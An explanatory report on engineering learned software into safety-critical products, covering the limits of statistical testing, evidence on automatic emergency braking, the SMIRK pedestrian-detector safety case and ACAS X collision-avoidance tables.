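# Machine learning in safety-critical products: where limited use works, and the pressure to extend it

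## What makes a product safety-critical, and why learned software is hard to fit in

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a consensus study from the US National Academies, defines a safety-critical system as an engineered system whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment. Examples include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and railway signals. The study covers practice up to the end of 2024 and considers only physical harm, leaving out chatbots and the broader concerns known as AI safety. Machine learning produces software by using an algorithm to fit numerical parameters to data, instead of having a programmer write out rules. Cars, aircraft equipment and medical devices now use software made this way.

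Engineers define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, and they call a system safe when its risk falls below what society will tolerate. The tolerable level depends on the context. The Wright brothers, for example, accepted risks that no airline passenger would. Where engineers have had decades to reduce risk, they have made it very low. Using 2022 figures, the National Academies estimated that a person who took one commercial jet flight every day would fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

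### The conventional method, on a garage door

An electric garage door opener is about the simplest product that needs the full method. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2015), the US regulator of household goods, first issued a standard for openers in 1991 because of one hazard, entrapment, in which a moving door pins someone.

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, listing the ways a garage door opener could hurt someone and the causes of each. For example, the door could come down on a child because the motor keeps driving, a sensor has failed, or a wall switch has stuck. In the risk assessment, they rate the likelihood and severity of each hazard. Entrapment is unlikely on any one closing, but a household closes its door hundreds of times a year and the injury can be fatal, so it ranks near the top. For each risk that is too high, they choose a safeguard, in this case a mechanism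 that reverses the door when it hits something.

The safeguard then needs a requirement precise enough to test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inherent entrapment protection requirements*, a closing door must begin to reverse within two seconds of touching an obstruction, return to the fully open position and stop there. The first foot of travel from the top is exempt. Because the reversing mechanism might fail, the federal rules also require another safeguard. One permitted version, described in the trade association DASMA's *Federal and State Residential Garage Door Operator Legislation Guidelines* (2024), tracks the door's position in steps of an inch or less and reverses the door if it is not where it should be.

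Engineers design a motor, a sensor and some code to meet those requirements. Verification checks whether the product meets them. For example, testers close the door on a test obstruction and time the reversal. Validation checks whether the requirements serve their purpose. A door that reverses in 1.9 seconds every time passes verification, but it fails validation if 1.9 seconds of pressure is too much for a toddler's chest. After the sale, the maker monitors the product, because springs weaken and customers report problems. For certification, the maker submits the documented evidence to whoever must approve the product. The Consumer Product Safety Commission has a mandatory rule for garage door openers, which it has revised several times to follow changes in a private standard, UL 325.

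Engineers often draw this process as a V, with requirements and design running down the left arm and tests running up the right. In many industries they also assemble a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use. The effort grows with the possible harm. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, a traffic light might need the lowest of four assurance levels and an aircraft's fly-by-wire controls the highest. At every level the method depends on written requirements, because the tests, code reviews and safety case all refer back to them.

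### What changes when the software is learned

The manufacturer could add a camera and a neural network that recognises people, so that the door stops before it touches anyone. This would be a better product than a door that stops only on contact, but the engineering difficulties start with the requirement.

Nobody can write down, in pixels, what a person in a doorway looks like, so the engineers collect pictures, label each one "person" or "clear", and run an algorithm that adjusts millions of parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. According to the National Academies, this makes the set of training examples the specification for a learned component. That specification is always incomplete, since no one can photograph every person in every light, and safety depends on the assumption that an input between known examples will get an answer between theirs. Engineers cannot find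 the gaps by reading the code or the parameters of a large network, so they have to rely on testing for verification.

The errors of learned software are statistical. Training reduces a measure of average error, but seldom to zero, and even a perfect score on the training pictures does not guarantee correct results on new ones. Some errors are systematic but hard to notice. The National Academies describe a program for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of bears. A network that detects people in a garage doorway could similarly learn to treat a switched-on light as evidence of a person.

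Average accuracy also hides failures in rare cases that matter. If a crawling toddler appears in one training picture in 10,000, a network that misses every toddler loses only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. The National Academies favour a catalogue of scenarios, in which engineers divide the conditions of use into situations, set an accuracy target for each, and gather data until the component meets it. The targets are strictest where an error would do most harm. This approach seems right, but it covers only the situations that someone has thought to include.

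Every product has an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which its maker intends it to work. For the opener, these might be a single-width door, a lamp over the threshold and a camera at a fixed height. A learned component is also limited by the coverage of its training data, which may not match that domain. Distribution shift is the difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. It can arise because the training pictures left out part of the domain, such as doors that face a low sun, or because they came from a simulator, which may be used when the real scene, such as a child under a closing door, is too dangerous to stage. It can also arise when the mix of cases changes. If a veterans' hospital adopts an imaging system trained on a university hospital's patients, cases that were rare in training become common, and the error rate rises.

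The performance of learned software can drop steeply when conditions change. The National Academies describe a drone race in which a learned controller beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, the human champions easily outflew it.

A second component, called an out-of-distribution detector, could flag unfamiliar inputs so that the door stops relying on the network, but the detector makes errors too. It compares a new picture with the training pictures using features the network has learned, and a network learns only the features its task required. If everyone in the training pictures was standing up, the detector may miss a difference in posture. The National Academies point out that testing the detector involves a paradox, because engineers need examples of unknown inputs but will want to train on them once they have some. They can hold a few back as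 a test set, but no one can check before release that those examples resemble the unfamiliar inputs the door will encounter in use.

### The arithmetic of proof

With weaker written requirements, the safety argument depends more on testing, and what testing can show is limited by how long the test runs. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The probability of running *T* hours without one is e^(−*rT*). To rule out a rate of *r* or worse with 95% confidence, testers need a failure-free run long enough that a product with that rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing it. Setting e^(−*rT*) = 0.05 gives *T* = ln 20 / *r*, or about 3/*r* hours. For 99% confidence, the figure is about 4.6/*r*. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) tabulates both. The same rule holds for devices that act on demand, with demands in place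 of hours. If one failure occurs during the test, the 95% figure rises to about 4.7/*r*.

This is manageable for the garage door. Showing that the reversal fails on fewer than one obstruction in 10,000 takes 30,000 test closings without a failure, which a rig running one a minute can finish in three weeks. It is much harder in aviation. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, limits the probability of a failure condition according to its severity. The right-hand column below applies the 3/*r* rule to those limits.

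| Failure condition | Effect on people | Permitted probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few | about 10⁻⁷ or less | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less | 3 billion |

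A single unit would take about 340,000 years to run for three billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examined ways to shorten the testing and found none that worked. For a target failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission, 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take an expected 114 years to produce the first failure. Extrapolating from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs did not help either, because in one of the paper's examples, finding the last necessary bug alone would take 340,000 years.

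Cars have a less demanding safety target of the same kind. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate, at 95% confidence, a death rate no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. A larger fleet would take less time, but running one usually means carrying the public before that rate has been demonstrated.

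"95% confidence" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, it means that a product with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that the product has a 95% probability of being good. (Ladkin's own gloss, a better than 19-in-20 chance that the property holds, confuses the two.) Calculating the probability that the product is good requires Bayesian methods, which start from a prior, the probabilities that the assessors assigned to different failure rates before the test. Strong prior confidence can reduce the required test mileage to a feasible amount. For conventional software, much of that confidence could come from a disciplined development process, but it is less clear where it would come from for a trained network.

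Ladkin is strict about the rule's conditions. The test must catch every failure, and the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test. Distribution shift violates the second condition by definition. Hidden dependencies can also invalidate the inference. Assessors once switched on a GPS jammer near software whose developer had assured them that it did not use GPS, and the software soon stopped working properly.

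The evidence also applies to only one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that each new version of a self-driving system needs some new road testing. But the National Academies hold that a system working among novel objects needs to continually detect novelties, collect data on them and retrain, and each retraining produces a new version.

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ by test flights would take three billion hours, so aviation must do it another way. The FAA traces the number to Concorde. British regulators wanted all catastrophic system failures together to stay below 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, assumed that there were at most a hundred kinds, and gave each an equal share. Under an accompanying rule, no single failure, however improbable, may be catastrophic. Engineers therefore calculate the number for combinations of failures in parts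 whose individual rates they can measure. For software that cannot be exhaustively tested, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, validating them and verifying the design against them, with more rigour where failure would have worse consequences. Conventional software can thus be accepted without a calculated failure rate, on the basis of the system's architecture and development assurance. A learned component can still rely on the architecture, but development assurance presupposes requirements that it does not have. Aviation authorities are only now working out a substitute, called learning assurance.

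### Ninety-seven per cent and one in a billion

A common baseline for a safety-critical system, according to the National Academies, is an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or 99.9999999% success. The best image classifier they cite labels 97.0% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs. They conclude that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

The first figure counts wrong labels per picture, while the second, as used in aviation, counts catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour. Comparing them requires knowing how many pictures the system handles in an hour and how many wrong labels lead to harm. At ten pictures a second, a 3% error rate gives over a thousand wrong labels an hour, but nearly all of them may be harmless, because the next frame corrects them or because mistaking one breed of dog for another makes no difference to how a door should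 operate. Going the other way, Butler and Finelli convert a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour mission, at ten inputs a second, into about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. The true gap could therefore be much wider or much narrower than the two figures suggest. Later frames can't be relied on to correct errors either, since a network that misses a person in one frame tends to miss the same person in the next.

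The accuracy figure is also old, from a 2019 paper. Elsewhere in their study, the National Academies use 95% and compare it with a figure that has one nine too many. They also attribute 10⁻⁹ to IEC 61508, whereas Ladkin puts that standard's strictest level at 10⁻⁸ per hour and notes that it sets no explicit number for software. The contrast is best read as an illustration, and its point would hold under any plausible update. Even a classifier a thousand times better would not be fit to be the only thing preventing a fault from causing a death, so the system around it has to make up the difference.

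The National Academies committee sees machine learning researchers and safety engineers as two professions that hardly talk to each other. Machine learning researchers compete on benchmark scores for isolated components and value models that work everywhere, so only the training data defines the conditions in which a model should be used. Safety engineers start from stated conditions and want components they can interpret and trace. Some safety standards forbid certain uses of machine learning. The committee writes that machine learning researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining the risks, and that companies have put systems in public places without ensuring that they have the properties needed to keep people safe. It wants a joint discipline, with learned components redesigned to hold a verified accuracy across their whole domain. That requires research,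 but in the meantime engineers can confine the learned components they use now.

### How practice confines a learned component

Eight measures recur, and products usually combine several. The FAA held in *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the predecessor of its current guidance, that one fail-safe technique is seldom adequate on its own. The measures would apply to the camera-equipped garage door as follows.

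- *A narrow operational design domain.* The maker sells the camera only for single-width doors with a lamp over the threshold. Fewer conditions mean fewer pictures to collect and fewer surprises. Something has to enforce the limits, and a light meter does so more dependably than another network.
- *An advisory role.* The network sends a message to the owner's phone, and the owner decides whether to close the door. A mistake by the network then does harm only if the owner makes one as well. The protection thins out when people stop checking advice that is nearly always right, or nearly always a false alarm.
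- *A limited power to act.* The network may stop the door but can never close it, so a false alarm costs the owner some inconvenience. This works wherever one action is close to harmless. Stopping is harmless in a garage and can be dangerous on a freeway.
- *Redundant sensors.* An infrared beam crosses the doorway as well. If the camera misses one person in 100 and the beam one in 1,000, both miss only one in 100,000, provided that the misses are independent. Butler and Finelli found the same assumption doubtful for separately written programs, and a splash of mud can cover a lens and a beam together.
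- *An independent check.* A short conventional program watches the load on the motor and reverses the door whatever the network's output. Engineers can write a requirement for this program and verify it by the old method. Much of the safety argument can then rest on the check.
- *A fallback.* When the network's output is not trustworthy, the opener reverts to plain contact reversal, or stops and sounds a buzzer. A fallback needs a trigger, often the fallible out-of-distribution detector. It also has to be safe in whatever situation sets it off.
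- *A locked model.* The maker fixes the parameters at approval, so the test evidence continues to describe the product on sale. The price is that the opener learns nothing from new situations until the maker tests and releases another version.
- *Human supervision.* Someone watches the door close with a thumb on the button. It is cheap to add and hard to verify, since a person who has watched a thousand uneventful closings may not be looking at the next one.

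In cars, the main distinction is whether a human driver supervises. The industry grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5 on a scale set by SAE, an engineers' society. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the car may steer, brake and accelerate, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Levels 3 to 5, known as automated driving, the car does the whole driving task within its operational design domain and no driver supervises it. At Level 3 someone must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the car needs no human while it stays within its domain, and at Level 5 the domain has no limits.

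A driver assistance system and an automated driving system can share cameras, computers and even the same network, but their safety arguments differ. With a driver at the wheel, a hazard the network misses leads to a collision only if the driver misses it too, so the maker can count on the driver to the extent that drivers pay attention. Without a driver, other safety measures have to compensate for every miss. The terms are easy to confuse. The National Academies refer at one point to a "Level 4 driver assistance system", which is a contradiction on the scale they set out two chapters earlier.

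## Automatic emergency braking and the skills one component demands

Automatic emergency braking applies a car's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted in time. Most new cars in the United States now have it. It relies on several of the measures described for the garage door: limiting the learned component's power to act, using a second sensor, and keeping a human in charge.

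### How the brake works

Carmakers seldom publish the details of their emergency braking systems. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) documented every step of their work on SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator. They based it on the architecture of an existing pedestrian detection system to keep it relevant to industry.

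A radar unit detects an object ahead, tracks it, and measures its distance and relative speed. Ordinary code divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if speeds and directions stay the same. At 70 km/h, a person standing 78 metres ahead is four seconds away. When the time to collision drops below four seconds, the code sends the latest camera image to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. The network draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and gives the box a confidence score. If the score exceeds a fixed threshold, another network checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules reject impossible detections, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, SMIRK brakes with full force.

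The main network therefore only has to classify something the radar has already found. A system that brakes for cars works in much the same way, with a network trained on vehicles. Production systems usually sound a warning before they brake.

The brake's limits matter as much as its accuracy. It can't steer or accelerate, it acts for only a few seconds at a time, and the driver keeps driving throughout. SAE's scale puts momentary interventions like this at Level 0, although Borg and colleagues class SMIRK as Level 1. If the system misses a hazard, the driver is no worse off than in a car without it, unless they have come to rely on it. The one new danger the system adds is braking for no reason.

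### Missed braking and false braking

Engineers can reduce missed braking by lowering the confidence threshold, but the car will then brake more often when there is no danger. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a million cars together face 10,000 pedestrian emergencies a year. Each car also meets 1,000 harmless objects a year, such as signs on a bend, that appear on radar to be on a collision course, which makes a billion in total. With a low threshold, the system brakes in 99% of the emergencies and for one in 100,000 of the harmless objects. With a high threshold, those rates fall to 90% and one in ten million.

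| Threshold | Emergencies braked for | Emergencies missed | False brakings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| High | 9,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

At the low threshold, half of all brakings would be false even with an error rate of one in 100,000, because harmless objects are so much more common than emergencies. Raising the threshold adds 900 misses and removes 9,900 false brakings, so the low threshold is better only if a false braking does, on average, less than one-eleventh of the harm of a miss. The driver will also avoid some of the collisions that the system misses, which strengthens the case for the high threshold.

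Borg and colleagues assessed the same two hazards in a workshop. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, with a high risk of death, but highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated false braking, which they call ghost braking, as potentially fatal too, because the car behind may not stop in time, and almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counteract it.

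In 2015 Honda recalled Acura models from 2014 and 2015 because their automatic braking system could mistake a metal fence or guardrail for an obstacle and brake suddenly. Metal reflects radar strongly, which is one reason to check the radar's readings against a camera's.

The time-to-collision threshold involves a similar choice. Many collisions that seem likely four seconds ahead never happen, for example because the pedestrian finishes crossing. Waiting longer reduces false interventions but leaves the car less road in which to stop.

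### The evidence from the road

Most of the large-scale US evidence comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which eleven carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), nine of the carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles. Analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, matched these records by vehicle identification number with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states.

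The analysts did not know how far each car had been driven, so they used quasi-induced exposure. They counted crashes in which the car struck the back of another vehicle, which emergency braking should prevent, and crashes in which the car was struck from behind, which it should not affect. They used the second count as a proxy for how much time the car spends in traffic. Cars with emergency braking had 115,248 striking crashes and 364,432 struck ones, a ratio of 0.32. Cars without it had 467,649 and 618,350, a ratio of 0.76. The raw counts imply a 58% reduction in striking crashes. The published estimate is 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 50%. It is lower because the statistical model adjusts for differences in drivers, roads and vehicles, and because the analysts tried to remove the effect of other reasons that newer cars crash less.

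False braking could bias the method. A car that brakes for no reason is more likely to be hit from behind, which would raise its count of struck crashes and make emergency braking look more effective than it is. In defence of the method, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) cites comparisons that used actual mileage. The study also gives results by injury and model year.

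| Rear-end crashes | Reduction, model years 2015–17 | Reduction, model years 2021–23 | Reduction, all years studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45.5% | 51.6% | 49.1% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 49.1% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 36.1% | 44.3% | 41.8% |

Only the improvement for all crashes is statistically significant. The analysts knew whether a car was built with emergency braking, but not whether the system was switched on at the time of the crash, so the benefit of a working system may be larger.

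Automatic emergency braking prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark, in bad weather, on curves, at intersections, and when fitted to full-size pickups. It also did less to prevent collisions with motorcycles, buses and large trucks than with cars. This is roughly the pattern to expect from detectors trained mostly on ordinary cars in good conditions, but crash records can't distinguish the effects of a weak detector from those of wet tyres or a heavy vehicle. Vehicle models that failed NHTSA's braking tests also did worse on the road, which suggests that the tests are a useful measure of road performance.

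A follow-up, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), looked for conditions in which cars with the system make up an unusually large share of crashes. For rear-end crashes, these were curves, wintry roads and older drivers. For crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, the share was unusually high when the person hit was aged 15 to 19. These are associations, and the analysts did not control for improvements in the technology between model years, so the results are best used to decide where to look for faults.

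This evidence is not fully independent of the carmakers. The US Department of Transportation pays for the whole PARTS programme, but every member, including the carmakers, must agree to decisions, according to NHTSA's *PARTS*. The published results combine the manufacturers, so buyers can't find out whose systems work badly. A separate study by General Motors and the University of Michigan found 57% fewer injury crashes in GM vehicles with emergency braking, according to CollisionWeek's *GM UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026). That is close to the PARTS figure, but both institutions also take part in PARTS. Even so, the bias would have to be very large to produce a 49% reduction from a system that did nothing.

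The evidence on pedestrians is much weaker. PARTS estimated that pedestrian braking cut frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. Later model years did not do significantly better. PARTS also found no difference between day and night, but it had only 4,168 such crashes involving equipped cars, which may be too few to reveal one.

In a 2022 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, estimated that automatic braking for pedestrians reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall. But she found no evidence of a benefit in the dark on roads without street lighting. About three-quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. The institute's president, David Harkey, told Carrier Management (2024) that this research had led it to ask NHTSA for a requirement covering performance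 in the dark.

This evidence compares drivers who have automatic braking with drivers who don't, whereas aviation would need billion-hour proofs. The brake has to prevent more harm than it causes, and a detector that misses some pedestrians can pass that test. The same numbers would be alarming in a car without a driver, because a system that prevents half of rear-end crashes fails to prevent the other half.

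### The US rule

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic emergency braking for vehicles and pedestrians on all new cars and light trucks. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians by day and by night (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimates that the standard would prevent at least 360 deaths and more than 24,000 injuries a year. The standard also tests for false braking, using a steel plate in the road and a gap between parked cars.

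John Bozzella, president of the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and make cars more expensive. Harkey complained that the September 2029 deadline was too late. In response to petitions, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the rules for warning signals and corrected an error in one pedestrian test, but kept the main requirements. The trade group sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

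In March 2026 the Department of Transportation told the court that it was drafting an amendment to give manufacturers two more years. The 2029 deadline still stood as of late April, according to Harris and colleagues, and it will remain unless the department adopts the amendment.

### A safety case for one detector

The US standard tests the finished car on a track. It does not cover how to build a pedestrian detector or how to argue that the detector is safe in situations outside the test. Carmakers do not publish such arguments, but Borg and colleagues set out to write a complete one for SMIRK and publish it.

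They needed a newer method because the main automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. A neural network that fails to recognise someone has not malfunctioned in that sense, since every part is working as designed. Another standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. For the learned component itself, they followed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

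1. Define the role of the learned component in the wider system.
2. Write safety requirements for it.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the model.
5. Verify it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Install it in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends in a written argument supported by documents such as test logs and data specifications, 34 in all. AMLAS supplies the structure, but the engineers must choose the numbers and justify them.

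SMIRK needed a large safety case even though its operational design domain was very narrow. It only had to work on a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who had to be upright and either standing still or moving steadily.

The team derived testable requirements from the two hazards. Within 50 metres, the detector could miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images. Within 80 metres, it had to identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy, and false detections could not exceed 0.1% of images. In 99% of five-image sequences, it could miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. It also had to detect people regardless of their size, upright pose or appearance. The 7% miss rate is less lax than it looks, because the camera takes ten pictures a second and the system has several chances to brake. The weakness is that the team adapted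 the numbers from earlier research, including a worked example in AMLAS, and checked that they suited SMIRK, rather than deriving them from a tolerable number of deaths.

The data requirements followed from the detector requirements. For example, the images had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at speeds from 0 to 15 km/h. The team ran each of the simulator's eight human figures through 616 scenarios, varying speed, angle and distance, and added 100 scenarios with plain shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake. They divided the figures between three data sets. A casually dressed man, a businessman and a woman in business casual clothes went into the development set, and two other adults went into an internal test set. A businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker went to the independent testers, so the final test used figures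 that the network had not been trained on.

The team trained a standard network with about 7.5 million parameters as the detector. They set its confidence threshold at 0.448, where false detections on their validation images met the 0.1% limit.

The out-of-distribution detector was an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers, then tries to rebuild it. It learns to do this well on pictures like those in its training data, so a large difference between the original and the rebuilt picture suggests something unfamiliar. Given the whole camera image, it could detect nightfall or fog but not a cone in the road, because the background accounted for most of the difference, so the team had to give it only the area around the detected object. It was unreliable within 10 metres, so they switched it off at that range.

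On the testers' images, the pedestrian detector without the autoencoder had a false detection rate of 0.21%, above the limit. Adding the autoencoder cut the rate to 0.015% by rejecting every cube and pyramid, but it also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, the share of images with a missed pedestrian rose from 0.18% to 3.2%. On the developers' internal test set, that share barely changed, from 0.28% to 0.31%, so only the testers' images revealed the problem.

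| Figure | Images | Missed by the detector alone | Missed with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
| Construction worker | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

The child was hard to detect mainly beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply. All 2,762 additional misses, however, occurred within 50 metres. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of them, probably because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. Each figure appears in roughly 31,000 images at that range, so SMIRK missed the worker in about 8% of his images, which is above the 7% limit. This matters because construction workers are especially likely to be standing in a road.

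Borg and colleagues treated children as the most troublesome group and concluded that SMIRK had met every requirement. The subgroup figures cast doubt on this, as does the requirement on sequences of five images. As written, it allows two or more misses in up to 1% of sequences, but the team scored the results against a limit of 3%, and the final figure of 2.3% meets only the looser limit. To its credit, the team published enough for an outsider to find these problems.

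In tests of the complete system, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, including four with the construction worker. It avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started within 20 metres of the car, and in one of these the car had hardly slowed when it hit her. SMIRK never braked for a plain shape. These results are encouraging, but 25 scenarios are a small sample of the 2,430 combinations the team had identified. SMIRK also permanently treats an object as an anomaly once the autoencoder has rejected it, so an error in a single frame can cancel the braking.

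All of this evidence is limited because it comes from a simulator. Only scripted objects appeared on the road, and the scenery hardly varied apart from drifting clouds. The detector learned to tell people from cylinders, but the simulations included no dogs, prams or roadside statues. Every pedestrian also had the same radar signature. The team warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a preliminary document that may later become a full standard. Like AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 covers requirements, data, training, testing and the assurance argument for a learned component. It links these to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 so that carmakers can fit them into their existing processes, and it also covers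 monitoring after release. It does not set an accuracy figure for a pedestrian detector.

### The people it takes

SMIRK had one main learned component and an unrealistically easy road, but it still needed several kinds of expertise, and specialists in one area had trouble seeing mistakes in another.

A safety engineer has to lead the hazard analysis and turn its results into limits on missed and false detections. The engineer should also ask where a figure like 7% came from. Domain experts know the road and the hardware. Borg and colleagues say they would have needed a sensor specialist to judge whether the simulated radar was realistic. Someone familiar with roadworks might have asked for construction workers in the training data.

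The data engineer has to split, check and store the data, and this work is easy to underrate. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so if some go into the training set and others into the validation set, the model is tested on images much like those it trained on. The SMIRK team therefore kept all the frames from each video in the same set. They also wrote automatic checks on the distances, positions and colours in the images. None of the partners volunteered to host the 185 gigabytes of data for the long term, and a national non-profit, AI Sweden, eventually took it.

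The machine learning engineer trains the model and decides what counts as the best version of it. This decision determines which errors the product will make. The measure built into the SMIRK team's software gave most weight to drawing boxes precisely. The team replaced it with a simpler one that a safety assessor could understand.

Testers need to be independent of the developers. In this project, the company Semcon led the model's development, and another company, Infotiv, tested it on figures that the developers had held back. Both belonged to the same consortium, so the testing was less independent than an outside assessment, but it did reveal the rise in missed pedestrians.

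SMIRK had no field monitoring because it only ran in a simulator. In a real product, someone has to collect drivers' reports of sudden braking, work out that the braking happened beside metal fences, and have the authority to start a recall. PARTS does part of this job for the whole industry, but its first figures for model year 2023 didn't come out until January 2025.

These people also have to understand each other. In the SMIRK project, a detection counted as a false positive if the network's box overlapped too little with the true outline of the pedestrian. To a safety engineer, a false positive meant braking when no pedestrian was there, and braking for a real person was correct even if the box was badly drawn. The team spent considerable time resolving this confusion and advises other projects to train their staff on the difference. Liability also made cooperation harder. The industrial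 partners were so reluctant to attach their names to a safety claim that the project largely removed the record of who contributed what.

Engineers in industry describe similar difficulties. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, most of them from five companies in fields such as cars and telecommunications. The interviewees included developers, a requirements engineer and a functional safety manager. The researchers identified 17 challenges from the interviews and sorted them into six groups.

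Specifying data was difficult even for people whose job it was. Six interviewees said that requirements for how varied or complete the data should be were missing. One recalled being told to collect images in varying weather and asked what that meant. Another asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" The insurance institute's findings show that the answer can matter a great deal for pedestrian braking. Several interviewees said that their companies chose data by habit, and five said that the safety standards they used gave no suitable guidance on machine learning. One explained that ISO 26262 sets failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software.

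Interviewees also had difficulties with runtime monitors, which check a model while it is in use. They did not know which confidence score to rely on or what it implied about safety. A car's computer has little capacity to spare for a monitor. One interviewee had seen a monitor reduce the share of true detections, as the autoencoder did in SMIRK. Another objected that companies were moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, when it should rest on both. Some interviewees could not inspect the model because a supplier kept the details secret. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid such restrictions, since engineers can't analyse how a component fails without looking inside it.

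Ten interviews can't show how common these problems are, and the companies' own contacts proposed the candidates. The interviews also took place before ISO/PAS 8800 was published, which may have resolved some of the complaints about standards. A standard will do less to change working habits. In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) asked 30 people in the machine learning industry about using hazard analysis for social and ethical risks. The participants saw value in its structure but expected trouble fitting it into their companies' pace of work.

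## Aircraft collision avoidance: a neural network checked against a complete table

Aircraft collision avoidance is a rare case in which engineers can list every input the neural network will receive and already have an answer for each one. Carmakers, by contrast, can test a pedestrian detector on only a sample of the scenes it will process.

Airliners carry a system called TCAS II, which detects other aircraft on a collision course and tells the pilots to climb or descend. It often raises false alarms. Its intended successor is a family of systems called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, the version meant to replace TCAS II, gives the same kind of vertical advice. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, also advises turning left or right.

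### A table of advisories

The designers of ACAS X model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states (such as the position and speed of the other aircraft), a set of possible advisories, the probability that each advisory leads to each later state, and a penalty for bad outcomes. The penalty is large for a near-collision and small for a needless alert. A computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft are closest, calculates a score for every advisory in every state, and stores the scores in a table. About once a second in flight, the system works out the current state and issues the advisory with the highest score.

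Nothing in this table is learned, and engineers can inspect any entry, but its size is a drawback. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes of scores. The horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 GB after thinning by a factor of about 180. An aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory for the system (a gibibyte, or GiB, is about 7% larger than a gigabyte), while the latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB.

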